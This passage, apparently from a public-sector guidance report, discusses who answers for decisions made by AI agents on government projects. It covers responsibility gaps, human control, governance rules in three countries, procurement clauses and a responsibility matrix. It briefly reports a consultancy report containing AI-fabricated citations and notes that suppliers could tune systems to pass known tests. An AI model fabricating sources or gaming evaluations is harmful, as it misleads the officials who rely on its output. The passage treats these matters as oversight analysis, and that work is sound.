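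A many-hands case has too many contributors, but each contribution came from a person, and a patient investigator can usually find out who did what. Matthias's gap can arise with just one operator and one machine. The station example involves both problems, but most of the difficulty would remain if a junior scheduler had made the same 90 changes under the same limit. The director would still have set a limit with no cap on the total, and the contractors would still have followed each instruction without asking about the closure. However, the scheduler could explain each change, and the department could ask whether a competent scheduler would have noticed the closure slipping. Using the agent removes that one person from the inquiry. If the department blames only the AI, it will overlook faults it would have had anyway.

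Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and companies produce gaps in blame even without AI, and that AI adds new kinds, partly by making the system harder for anyone to understand.

### Blame for the choice to deploy

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a survey of the debate, sorts those who have replied to Matthias into people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who think the gaps exist but need not worry anyone, and people who are worried. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defends a more optimistic view and challenges the pessimists to make their case.

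The most important reply for government projects is that, as with the overnight steel orders, responsibility can lie with the person who decided to use the system. That decision can meet both the knowledge and control conditions. The person may not have known what the system would do, but they knew, or should have known, that they could not predict it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. They hold that the commander, given enough knowledge and training, is to blame for deciding to use it. They would say the same of a manager at a car maker who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about the developers, who have less say in such decisions.

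Matthias nearly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that the lift manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a separate matter. In another footnote he argues that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance cannot help to settle who is responsible, because it does not rule out an error. Yet people are often blamed when they had only this kind of statistical knowledge. A builder who leaves a trench unfenced overnight does not know who will fall into it, or when, but is still to blame if someone does. In his first premise, Matthias therefore demands more knowledge than people normally require of each other.

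How far the reply applies depends on how broadly one describes the failure. A description as broad as "software can go wrong" would make every deployer to blame for everything, while one as narrow as these particular 90 changes would mean that nobody is ever to blame. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, offers a sensible middle course. An executive need not foresee a particular subordinate's specific act, but some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions. One way to apply this is to ask whether the description would have suggested a precaution. "Many small changes may add up to a large one" passes because it suggests a weekly cap. The problem is also an old one in purchasing, where buyers sometimes split an order to stay under a spending limit. On this test, the station failure contains little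 or no responsibility gap, provided that someone had the authority to add the cap and could reasonably have found out that it was missing.

For other failures, it would be harder to hold a named person responsible fairly. Suppose the agent had misread an unusual abbreviation in a site report and concluded that some steel had arrived, although the programme had tested the agent on 1,000 earlier reports without finding any such error. Everyone might then have taken reasonable care. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise, would accept that nobody was culpable. They reason that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as was technically feasible.

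Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable and acceptable. They object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers and regulators have for bridges, and that the question should not be left to technical experts alone. This objection is strong because an SRO who wants to show that the programme took reasonable care with a scheduling agent can point to few accepted standards, and the supplier should not be the only one to say what would have been enough.

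### Answering for a failure without being at fault

An SRO has to explain the missed closure even if nobody deserves blame, and a good explanation may include the finding that everyone acted reasonably. Nyholm and Lang go further in their work on healthcare AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect. They accept that such systems create responsibility gaps, and propose that the people involved voluntarily take some moral responsibility for outcomes for which they are not strictly to blame.

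This is attractive in a project, where SROs accept a role before anything has gone wrong. But Thompson points out that when a political leader "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers few consequences and the search for those who contributed often stops. A minister or SRO can sincerely accept responsibility for the missed closure without changing the £25,000 limit.

Refusing to look at individuals also makes it harder to prevent the same failure from happening again. In Thompson's example, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It wrote of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared", without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which posts to redesign. An SRO's account of the missed closure therefore needs to set out who did what, even if nobody deserves punishment.

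### Four gaps that need different remedies

So far "the gap" has mostly meant a gap in blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is one of four gaps. The second column of the table follows their definitions, and the other two columns apply them to the station.

| Gap | What is missing | In the station example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who meets the conditions for fair blame | The engineers knew the agent's weakness and the director could have set a cap, but nobody had both the knowledge and the power | Telling whoever sets the limits how the agent can fail, before they set them |
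| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | The planner cannot tell a contractor why a crew moved | A record of what prompted each change, and staff who can interpret it |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain public decisions to a forum | Only the supplier can reconstruct what the agent did | A right to the supplier's records, and officials who understand them |
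| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to meet it | The director thinks the planner is protecting the closure, and the planner thinks the agent is | Giving one person that task, with the time and authority for it |

The public accountability gap is closest to the worry in the Belfast Paper. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it partly to the automation of government agencies, which moved much of the discretion over cases from individual officials to the people who write the software and analyse the data. These people often work for private companies, and the public rarely questions them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors to some US states who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. On the station programme, whoever configured the agent to fill idle days made a choice about priorities,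 even if it looked like a technical setting.

Because the gaps have different causes, a remedy for one can leave the others open. One popular proposal is explainable AI, meaning systems whose workings people can inspect. However, an explanation may come only after a failure, take a long time to produce and make sense only to a few specialists. It would then help an investigator, but it would not have given the director a chance to prevent the failure. An explanation is also not always needed to assign blame, since a person who knows that a system is opaque can still be to blame for using it carelessly.

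New liability rules can help a department recover its £1.8m, but a rich supplier may pay without changing its conduct, and the rules do not cover risky conduct that happens to cause no provable harm. If the closure had gone ahead by luck, leaving out the cap would have been just as bad a decision, but nobody would have had a claim.

### When blame lands on the nearest person

When it is unclear who is to blame, a department under pressure may blame whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

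One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so the pilots had to fly manually without the usual protections. One of the younger pilots pulled the nose up, which put the aircraft into a stall. Pushing the nose down ends a stall, but the pilots got little help in working that out. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

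The French investigators listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, though some mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. Elish argues that the younger two pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, then had to take over without warning when the automation failed, though she does not claim that the pilots flew well. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

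Elish's evidence is mostly press coverage and official reports, so it shows that operators can be blamed this way but not how often they are. In one of her cases, the press blamed the computer and not the technicians. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way of seeing the malfunction. Elish expects crumple zones to form when an accident becomes public immediately and the operator seems to have been able to act.

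Both are true of the station. A missed closure is public on the day, and everyone associates the schedule with the planner. A press officer could say that "a planner reviews the agent's proposals", but the planner reviews 80 proposals a week and did not review the 40 that caused the damage. Elish writes about operators, not senior officials, but an SRO could face the same mismatch between blame and control if they have a public letter of appointment and no information about what the agent is doing.

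### Testing the station for meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of the use of force. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical basis with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Both apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and organisation.

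Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one identifiable person in the chain of design and use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for the system's behaviour, and be able to live up to that role.

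Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a self-driving car could be under meaningful human control without supervision if it keeps to a dedicated lane with signs it can read. A person who approves every action without understanding any of them does not satisfy tracing.

The station arrangement fails the tracking condition. The SRO and the director's most important reason for their decisions that month was to be ready for the closure. The agent responded to idle days and clashes between crews, which are real but minor reasons, and did not respond to the closure at all. The condition allows people to make up for what the software misses, but no one with the closure in mind saw the 90 changes. A lock on the preparatory work would have brought the arrangement much closer to meeting the condition without adding any approvals.

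The condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A contractor paying an idle crew has a good reason to want the crane moved today, and the SRO has a good reason to leave it where it is. The theory raises the question of whose reasons are relevant, but somebody on the programme has to rank them and tell the supplier the ranking.

The station passes the tracing condition if the supplier explained to the director that the agent assessed each change separately. The director then had the knowledge, the authority and an understanding of the role. Otherwise, the director lacked that knowledge, and the engineers who had it did not hold the director's role. The planner could not fairly be held responsible instead, having had neither the information nor the power. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn about this split, in which several people each hold part of what responsibility requires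 and nobody can fairly be blamed.

An arrangement can meet only one of the two conditions. If the director knew about the weakness and ignored it, tracing succeeds and there is someone to blame, but the closure still fails. Someone who assigns responsibility by looking only for a name will miss that failure.

### What an appointment can close

An appointment can close the gap in public accountability if the person appointed gets access to the records and enough help to understand them. Without these, a select committee can question that person but will learn very little. An appointment can also close the gap in active responsibility if it is made early, because a director who is told in January that protecting the closure is their task, and that the agent is part of it, will act differently in February.

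Naming a planner to explain the AI agent's changes does little for moral accountability, because it does not make the changes explainable. If nobody can give reasons for a decision that needs them, the programme has to use a simpler tool or give the decision back to a person.

Appointments do the most harm in matters of culpability. A title does not make anyone blameworthy, and giving someone a title after a failure only makes them a scapegoat. But an appointment made in advance can create a duty that the person could later be to blame for neglecting. Thompson recommends that organisations in general appoint overseers to watch for structural faults and correct them, so that it is clear whom to blame if they do not. He adds that this requires new posts or bodies, rather than extra duties for people who are already busy.

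The assigner can check such an appointment in advance by asking whether the two conditions would hold in practice. On the station programme, the assigner would ask what the planner would see if the agent's changes began to threaten the closure, how soon, and what the planner could do about it. A planner who received a weekly total and a warning when preparatory work slipped, and who had the power to suspend the agent, could fairly be blamed for ignoring them. But if the planner would have only a log that nobody has time to read, the appointment just decides in advance who will take the blame.

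Some failures will still be nobody's fault, like the misread abbreviation. Matthias describes how people already treat such cases. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. An SRO in that position should be able to show the committee what precautions the programme took, say that no one was to blame, and explain what it will do differently.

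## Naming who answers for what, in government and at the supplier

An SRO can show a committee that a project took reasonable precautions only if particular people had the job of taking them. Official guidance mostly starts from the AI system and asks who owns it, but two decisions that rely on the same tool may belong to different people. For each decision on the project's list, the assigner can follow five steps:

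1. Name the one person who answers for the project decision, such as whether to move a booked closure.
2. Name the one person who answers for the AI system, including whether it suits this use and whether it should stay switched on.
3. Name whoever is responsible for the data, the choice of model, the deployment and the monitoring.
4. Write down how each of these people reports to the person who answers for the system, and how that person reports to the SRO.
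5. Check that everyone named has the authority, information, skill and time the role needs. If someone does not, change the role or the system before it goes live.

The stages and reporting lines follow the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026), guidance for teams that build, buy or use AI. Its questions include whether a team has identified an individual "who is ultimately accountable for the AI solution and its outputs", who is responsible for each stage, and how they report to that individual. The government offers these questions as a starting point, so a team could proceed without having identified anyone.

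The toolkit also recommends that an "AI governance officer" ideally lead the team that manages AI risk. This person looks after AI policies and processes for an organisation, directorate or team. Appointing one does not alone settle accountability for a project, because a governance officer normally has no power over its dates or budget and may know little about either.

On the station programme, the SRO would answer for moving the closure and the project director for what the agent may do alone. The head of project controls, whose team keeps the schedule and cost records, could answer for the agent as its system owner. Responsibility for the choice of model is harder to assign because the supplier made it. Somebody on the programme still has to accept that choice, and the supplier has to know whom to tell when the model changes.

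### Checking that a named person can do the job

One of the government's questions is whether the people responsible for an AI system have the authority to get the information they need and make changes. The simplest way to check is to have them try. A system owner who is allowed to suspend the agent can't use that authority at weekends if only the supplier can switch it off, and only in office hours.

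Information is harder to check, because a person can have plenty of it in the wrong form. The UK Government toolkit scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. A loss of £10,000 to £50,000 is minor and scores 2 for impact, while a loss of over £1m is catastrophic and scores 5. If the station's system owner gives the risk a likelihood of 3, the result is 6 for a single £20,000 change and 15 for the £1.8m total. An owner who considers one change at a time and never sees a running total would therefore report a small risk in good faith.

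The UK Government's AI Playbook for public bodies (2025) tells SROs to learn enough about AI to understand its risks and opportunities. The National Audit Office observes that leaders who are not specialists typically make the decisions on funding, scope and procurement, and that suppliers know far more than the officials they deal with. It recommends having someone who can cut through the "hype". An SRO need not be that person, but should be able to say from memory what the agent can do without approval and what would make them switch it off. A ten-minute rehearsal of a committee hearing would probably be a better test of this than a training certificate.

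The station's planner receives 80 proposals a week, or 16 every working day. If each takes 15 minutes to check properly, that is four hours a day. Checking the agent's other 40 weekly changes as well would bring the total to six hours and leave little time for planning. The programme would then have to hire someone, let the agent make fewer changes, or accept that some changes will go unchecked.

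The toolkit allows one person to hold several roles in a small project, but whoever chose the tool should not be the only judge of whether it works. Boards can help with this, and the Playbook recommends an AI review board or a programme-level board. The National Audit Office suggests that a department's audit committee ask whether accountability is clear even when the AI is part of another company's product. A board can challenge the people named, but if the board itself were named, no individual would be accountable.

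### How Australia and the United States assign the roles

Australia's rules are more explicit about AI. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most central government bodies. The agency's *Standard for accountability* requires each body to name one or more accountable officials, who answer for carrying out the policy. Each use of AI within the policy's scope also has an accountable use case owner, who must assess its impact, monitor it and reassess it when necessary. The body records the owner's name in an internal register, which it sends to the agency every six months.

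Both roles can be split. The agency recommends considering shared ownership between the business and technology sides, and owners can delegate their actions to other staff. Sharing makes sense for work that needs two kinds of knowledge. But on the station, the director and the planner each thought someone else was protecting the closure, and two owners could make the same mistake. The UK rule of one accountable person per matter is safer, as long as that person can call on both kinds of expertise. According to an analysis on socialcyber.co, the Australian framework's flexibility may also lead to inconsistent use.

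The Digital Transformation Agency added requirements for agents to its AI technical standard in June 2026. Under criterion AGT.1.1, agencies must assign "human accountability for decisions resulting from agentic AI systems". The agency suggests that this cover decisions an agent makes by itself over many steps, the results of several agents working together, and data exchanged with outside systems. The criterion addresses the concern in the Belfast Paper more directly than the UK toolkit does.

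The criterion gives "responsibilities" to the agents and accountability to a human, so it may leave no person with the everyday duty of seeing that the task is done properly. It is safer to give a person that duty too. The criterion also has less legal force than the word "must" suggests, since the agency only asks accountable officials to consider "strongly encouraging" use of the technical standard. The register has an entry for uses that do not apply the standard.

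In the US federal government, officials close to the work decide whether to accept the risk of using AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025) requires every agency to have a chief AI officer to promote and oversee its use of AI. Trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of each use. The office encourages agencies to choose officials who already answer for the outcome the AI is meant to serve.

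Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or critical infrastructure. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person accepting the risk, who must sign. Only the chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the officer must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid.

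The office presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions about building safety-critical public infrastructure. A US version of the station agent might qualify. A forecast of the cost of a new tax computer system probably would not, so nobody would have to sign for it. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The National Audit Office warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls, so the certificate should have an end date.

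| | UK | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI across the organisation | Senior leaders set the appetite for risk, and an AI governance officer may lead the work | One or more accountable officials | Chief AI officer |
| Who answers for one use of AI on a project | The SRO for the project, and ideally one individual for the system | Accountable use case owner | The official who accepts the risk |
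| Whether people can share the role | An SRO cannot share accountability outside a formal job share | Yes | One individual signs for each high-impact use |
| Main record of who it is | The SRO's appointment letter, which need not mention AI | Internal register of AI uses | Signed acceptance of risk, for high-impact uses |

The American signature is the most useful of these measures for a project because it shows that one person saw the objections and went ahead. A UK department could require it in the SRO's appointment letter without changing anything else.

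### A tool that one body owns and another relies on

The roles are hardest to assign when a central body owns the tool and a project in another department relies on it. Suppose the central body's model forecasts a nine-month delay to a prison programme, and the programme's SRO uses that forecast to set an opening date. The forecast turns out to be wrong, but the SRO could not have inspected the model and the central body did not choose the date.

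Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets an agency that has several uses for one AI system treat each use separately and give each its own accountable owner. Internally, the Digital Transformation Agency has a system owner for each computer system and an executive sponsor for each use of AI, who are jointly responsible for the AI's safe use. If two bodies divided responsibility this way, the central body's owner would answer for what the tool can do and the SRO would answer for relying on it. What each would have to explain would depend on what went wrong.

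| What went wrong | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|
| The tool did worse than its owner had claimed, on the kind of project it was built for | The tool's owner |
| The programme used the tool for something the owner had warned against | The SRO |
| The owner changed the model and told nobody | The tool's owner |
| The owner announced the change, but the programme kept the old forecast | The SRO |
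| The owner never stated what the tool was suitable for, and the programme never asked | Both, each for their own omission |

The SRO must still account for the late prison in every case. The table only determines who explains the fault behind the delay, and it works only if the owner has stated in writing what the tool is for, how well it performed in tests and how users will hear about changes. Two UK departments cannot normally sue each other under such an agreement, because both are legally part of the Crown, so if the owner breaks the agreement, the SRO has to take the matter to the accounting officers.

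The central body should do most of the monitoring. A single programme has only one forecast and one outcome, which is not enough to tell a bad model from bad luck. The central body can compare hundreds of forecasts with their outcomes, but only if departments report what happened.

An SRO may also be required to use a tool. Whoever imposed the requirement should then answer for it, and the SRO should record any objection at the time. A select committee may later ask whether an official intervened.

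### Whether a decision can lawfully be left to a system

Naming someone to answer for a decision does not make it lawful for an AI system to take that decision. This matters when an Act of Parliament gives a power to a particular person, for example when it gives a minister the power to approve the compulsory purchase of land beside a station.

UK law has long allowed officials to use ministers' powers on their behalf. In Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official had made the decision. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and also for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle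 it competently.

It is unsettled whether the Carltona rule extends to software. The practical argument for extending it is at least as strong as the argument for the rule was in 1943, since departments now make far more decisions and the minister would still answer for them. The argument against is that Lord Greene had in mind an official who could weigh the case and whom the minister could choose for their competence. Software also has no rank and owes the minister no duty. Parliament has sometimes avoided the question by legislating. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make benefit decisions for the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament may have thought the rule did not cover computers, or it may only have wanted to remove doubt.

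In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian court considered whether a decision requires a mental process. A tax official had entered details into a system that produced a letter from a template. The letter gave Mr Pintarich a sum to pay by a certain date and stated that the sum included the interest he owed. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest and that nobody had decided to cancel it.

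Two of the three judges in the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The official had not concluded that the interest should be cancelled, so the letter was not a decision, even though it looked like one. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that automated decisions were becoming ordinary and the law should recognise them. His objection is strong because a citizen who receives an official letter cannot tell what went on in anyone's mind. The majority's approach also lets a department disown its system's mistakes.

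The case involved a simple template and one tax law, so it does not settle how an Australian court would rule on an AI agent. It does show that an automated output may have no legal effect. Australia's parliament has dealt with this in some fields by legislating that a computer's decision counts as the minister's, as in the Migration Act 1958.

Most project decisions do not depend on a statutory power. When the station agent moves a crane, the department probably must pay the contractor who followed the instruction. English courts have long held businesses to the dealings of machines they set up, such as the car park ticket machine in Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking (1971). A department that lets an agent issue instructions would struggle to argue that nobody meant them. Awarding a contract is more sensitive, because the Procurement Act 2023 generally requires the buyer to explain to bidders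 how it assessed their tenders.

Whoever assigns responsibility should therefore ask whether each decision uses a statutory power, whom the Act names and whether it allows automation. If the Act does not mention automation, an authorised official should make the decision rather than just sign a list of the system's conclusions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* guidance suggests that the official should know the system's limits, be able to disregard its output and record their own reasoning wherever the decision calls for judgement.

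### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest towards giving a government post to an AI system. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, which had previously helped citizens obtain documents on a government website, as a member of his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details about human oversight.

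The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella's title did not change who was legally responsible. Diella also could not meet the definition of accountability, because a parliament can question a language model and get answers but cannot impose a consequence that matters to it.

It is unclear how much Diella has done with tenders. Respekt's *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, a 2026 Czech magazine article, says Diella already assesses them. But Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported in October 2026 that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected public procurement to start using AI that autumn, a year after Diella's appointment. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, is undated and says Ibrahimaj aims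 to start in the autumn of the following year, so the starting date is uncertain.

Diella still had the title in November 2026, when it presented by video a new model of centralised purchasing, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside it. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he now says the process will be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders can check every page. This is a considerable retreat from the idea that an incorruptible machine would be enough.

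Replacing officials with a system moves the opportunity for corruption to the people who build and configure it. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. An investigation does not prove guilt or show that anyone tampered with Diella. But a bidder who suspects unfair treatment would need to question that agency and the prime minister, because questioning Diella would reveal little.

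### What a contract can move to the supplier

The UK Government toolkit lists four ways to treat a risk: avoid it, limit it, accept it or transfer it. "Transference" means shifting some or all of the liability and responsibility to the third party best placed to manage the risk. For failures in a supplier's part of the system, the government recommends strong warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a promise that a product will perform in a stated way, and an indemnity is a promise to pay for a particular kind of loss.

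This works for liability because liability is a debt between two parties, who can agree which of them will bear it. A department owes public accountability to Parliament, which did not sign the contract and has not agreed to accept the supplier's answers in place of the department's. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) argues similarly that governments cannot shift public responsibility onto suppliers and should map every party's role, though its framework is untested.

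A committee can question a supplier too. In January 2024 members of Parliament questioned Fujitsu about Horizon, the accounting software whose errors had contributed to the conviction of innocent sub-postmasters. Fujitsu could answer for the software and for what it had told the Post Office, but not for the Post Office's decision to prosecute people based on the software's figures.

The toolkit also applies transference to a department's own staff. One treatment it suggests for poor accuracy is to tell end users that they use the outputs at their own risk and must verify them. The department pays no one to take on this risk, so its staff have to do the checking and may well be blamed for errors. That is fair if they have the time and sources to check. Otherwise, the department has created a moral crumple zone before anything goes wrong.

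Even where transference suits the risk, the department may recover very little. Suppose the station's supplier charges £150,000 a year and the contract limits its liability to one year's fees. The department could then recover at most about 8 per cent of its £1.8m. It might not recover even that, because each of the 90 changes was within the agreed limit and the agent arguably did what the contract described. The department would have a much better claim if the contract had required the agent not to change work needed for the closure.

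Information is therefore the most valuable thing the contract can provide, because the SRO needs it to prevent failures and to explain any that happen.

### The terms that matter

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that the supplier will decide how people supervise an AI system if the buyer does not specify it. They propose turning each principle into a requirement and then into a clause. The clause may set a minimum that every bidder must meet, a criterion for comparing bids or a test the system must pass before the buyer accepts it. They based the proposal on a review of earlier research and have not tried it on a real purchase.

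The US government has gone further towards setting actual contract terms. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and older contracts when agencies renew them. Some of its terms are compulsory and others are only encouraged.

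Notice of model changes comes first, because a new version can invalidate what the buyer learned from testing the old one. The office encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before introducing a new version, or to return to the previous version if the new one falls short. It also asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features. Abbasi and colleagues would let the buyer approve updates, but that may be unrealistic when every customer uses the same version of a product. A department could settle for enough notice to repeat its tests, and the right to suspend the system without penalty if the results are poor.

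Abbasi and colleagues give an example of a clause on access to logs for a system that handles cases. It requires that a person be able to override every AI recommendation and that the system record both the recommendation and the final decision. On the station, this clause would cover the 80 proposals that went to the planner but not the 40 changes that nobody reviewed. A contract for an agent therefore has to cover actions as well as recommendations. It should also guarantee access to the records after the contract ends, because the SRO remains accountable after the project closes.

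A buyer also needs to know when a supplier uses AI to do work that the buyer thinks people are doing. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a report on the computer system behind automated penalties for jobseekers. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed in the new version that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

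The refund dealt with some of the liability, but the department still had to replace the published report and defend its recommendations, which it said had not changed. The department might have caught the errors earlier if it had known to check for them, though checking references is sensible whoever wrote them. M-25-22 does not generally apply to AI that a contractor uses incidentally, which probably describes this case, but the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to decide whether a contract should make the supplier disclose such use. A contract for a report that will support a public decision should require disclosure. In the UK, a Cabinet Office policy note has since 2024 offered departments optional disclosure questions to put to bidders.

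M-25-22's strongest terms are on audit. Contracts must allow the agency to evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the supplier must provide the access and time to do so. Agencies must use test data they define themselves, and the supplier should not be able to see it, since a supplier who knows the test can tune the system to pass. The station programme could withhold from the supplier a schedule with a fixed closure date and test whether a series of small changes breaks it. Contracts must also not stop officials from telling colleagues how the supplier runs its own tests.

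An indemnity is still worth having, but its value depends on the cap and on how the contract describes a failure. A department that can get only some of these terms should give up part of the indemnity before it gives up notice, logs or audit.

### A responsibility matrix for the station

The responsibility matrix below puts these roles on one page. A marks the person who answers for the decision, and R marks anyone who helps carry it out. C marks anyone the decision-maker must consult first, and I marks anyone who must be told promptly. The system owner is the head of project controls. The AI agent has no column because it cannot be held accountable.

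| Decision | SRO | Project director | System owner | Planner | AI supplier | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the agent into use | A | R | C | C | C | I |
| Set what it may change alone, per change and per week | I | A | R | C | C | I |
| Choose and correct the data it reads | – | I | A | R | C | R |
| Accept a new version of the model | – | I | A | C | R | – |
| Let small changes take effect without approval | – | A | R | I | – | I |
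| Accept or reject a recommended change | – | A | I | R | – | C |
| Move the closure, or work locked to it | A | R | I | C | – | C |
| Suspend the agent | I | I | A | R | R | I |
| Explain a failure to Parliament | A | R | R | C | R | C |

Every row has exactly one A. Even when the A is in someone else's column, the SRO still answers to Parliament for the whole programme, including the decision to give that person the job. The supplier and the contractors have no A, though they may owe the department a lot of money if they fail in their tasks.

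The row on small changes would have made the most difference, because it makes the system owner responsible for tracking them. If the 90 harmful changes came at an even rate, the agent made 30 in the first week, at a cost of £600,000. An owner who checked the total that Friday could have suspended the agent and prevented the remaining £1.2m in costs. A weekly cap of £250,000 on changes to the preparatory work would have stopped the agent after 12 changes.

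The software's permissions have to match the matrix. Only the SRO may approve a change to work that is locked to the closure, so the agent's account must not be able to edit that part of the schedule. The system owner should test this by trying to make a forbidden change from the agent's account before the agent goes live, and again after every update.

The programme should replace the job titles in the matrix with people's names before anyone signs it. Each person also needs a named deputy, because the agent will keep working while its owner is on holiday. The programme should revise the matrix whenever one of those people leaves or the agent gains a new power. The entries in the supplier's column bind the supplier only if they also appear in the contract, so the programme needs to draft the matrix before it invites bids.

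## Deciding what a person must approve, watch or be able to stop

A responsibility matrix shows who answers for each decision, but not whether the AI system must wait for that person's approval. The station programme's system owner could approve each small change before it went out, watch the changes as they went out, or read about them at the end of the month. The owner would answer for the changes in all three cases, but could prevent harm only in the first two.

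### In the loop, on the loop, or no automation

With a human in the loop, a system's output has no effect until a person approves it. The planner's 80 weekly proposals work this way. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. A project can also leave a decision entirely to people and give the system no access that would let it act.

An arrangement is "on the loop" only if somebody is watching. The agent's 40 small changes a week went into a log, and a planner could in principle have reversed some of them. But nobody had the job of reading the log, although a supplier might still describe this arrangement as human oversight.

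The programme has to choose the level of human oversight for each decision, not once for the whole product. The same agent could rebook paint deliveries by itself, propose crane moves for the planner to approve, and have no access to the closure dates.

### Five criteria for choosing

The size of a commitment includes whatever depends on it. Moving a crane may cost a few thousand pounds, but if the crane has to lift beams into place before the closure, the move puts the closure at risk. Staff should also assess similar actions together, because a system can repeat a small action many times.

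How easily a decision can be reversed depends on time as well as cost. Suppose a contractor sends a crew to its new location four hours after receiving an instruction. Until then, the planner can cancel the change with a phone call. After that, reversing it means the programme pays for two moves. A person on the loop has to notice the problem, decide and act within those four hours. A planner who reads the log once a week cannot do that, however careful they are.

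Most project decisions can wait a few hours for a person, although speed is the usual argument for letting a system act alone. In an emergency, it may be enough to automate only the safer action. If sensors show the ground moving beside an excavation, a system can stop the work at once, since a false alarm would delay it by only some hours. The system can then leave a person to decide when to restart, because restarting while the ground is unsafe could kill someone.

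A decision's effects on people's rights or safety can justify requiring a person to approve it, even when it costs little. For example, moving noisy work to the night might cost the programme very little, but people who live beside the station would lose sleep, and that harm could not be undone.

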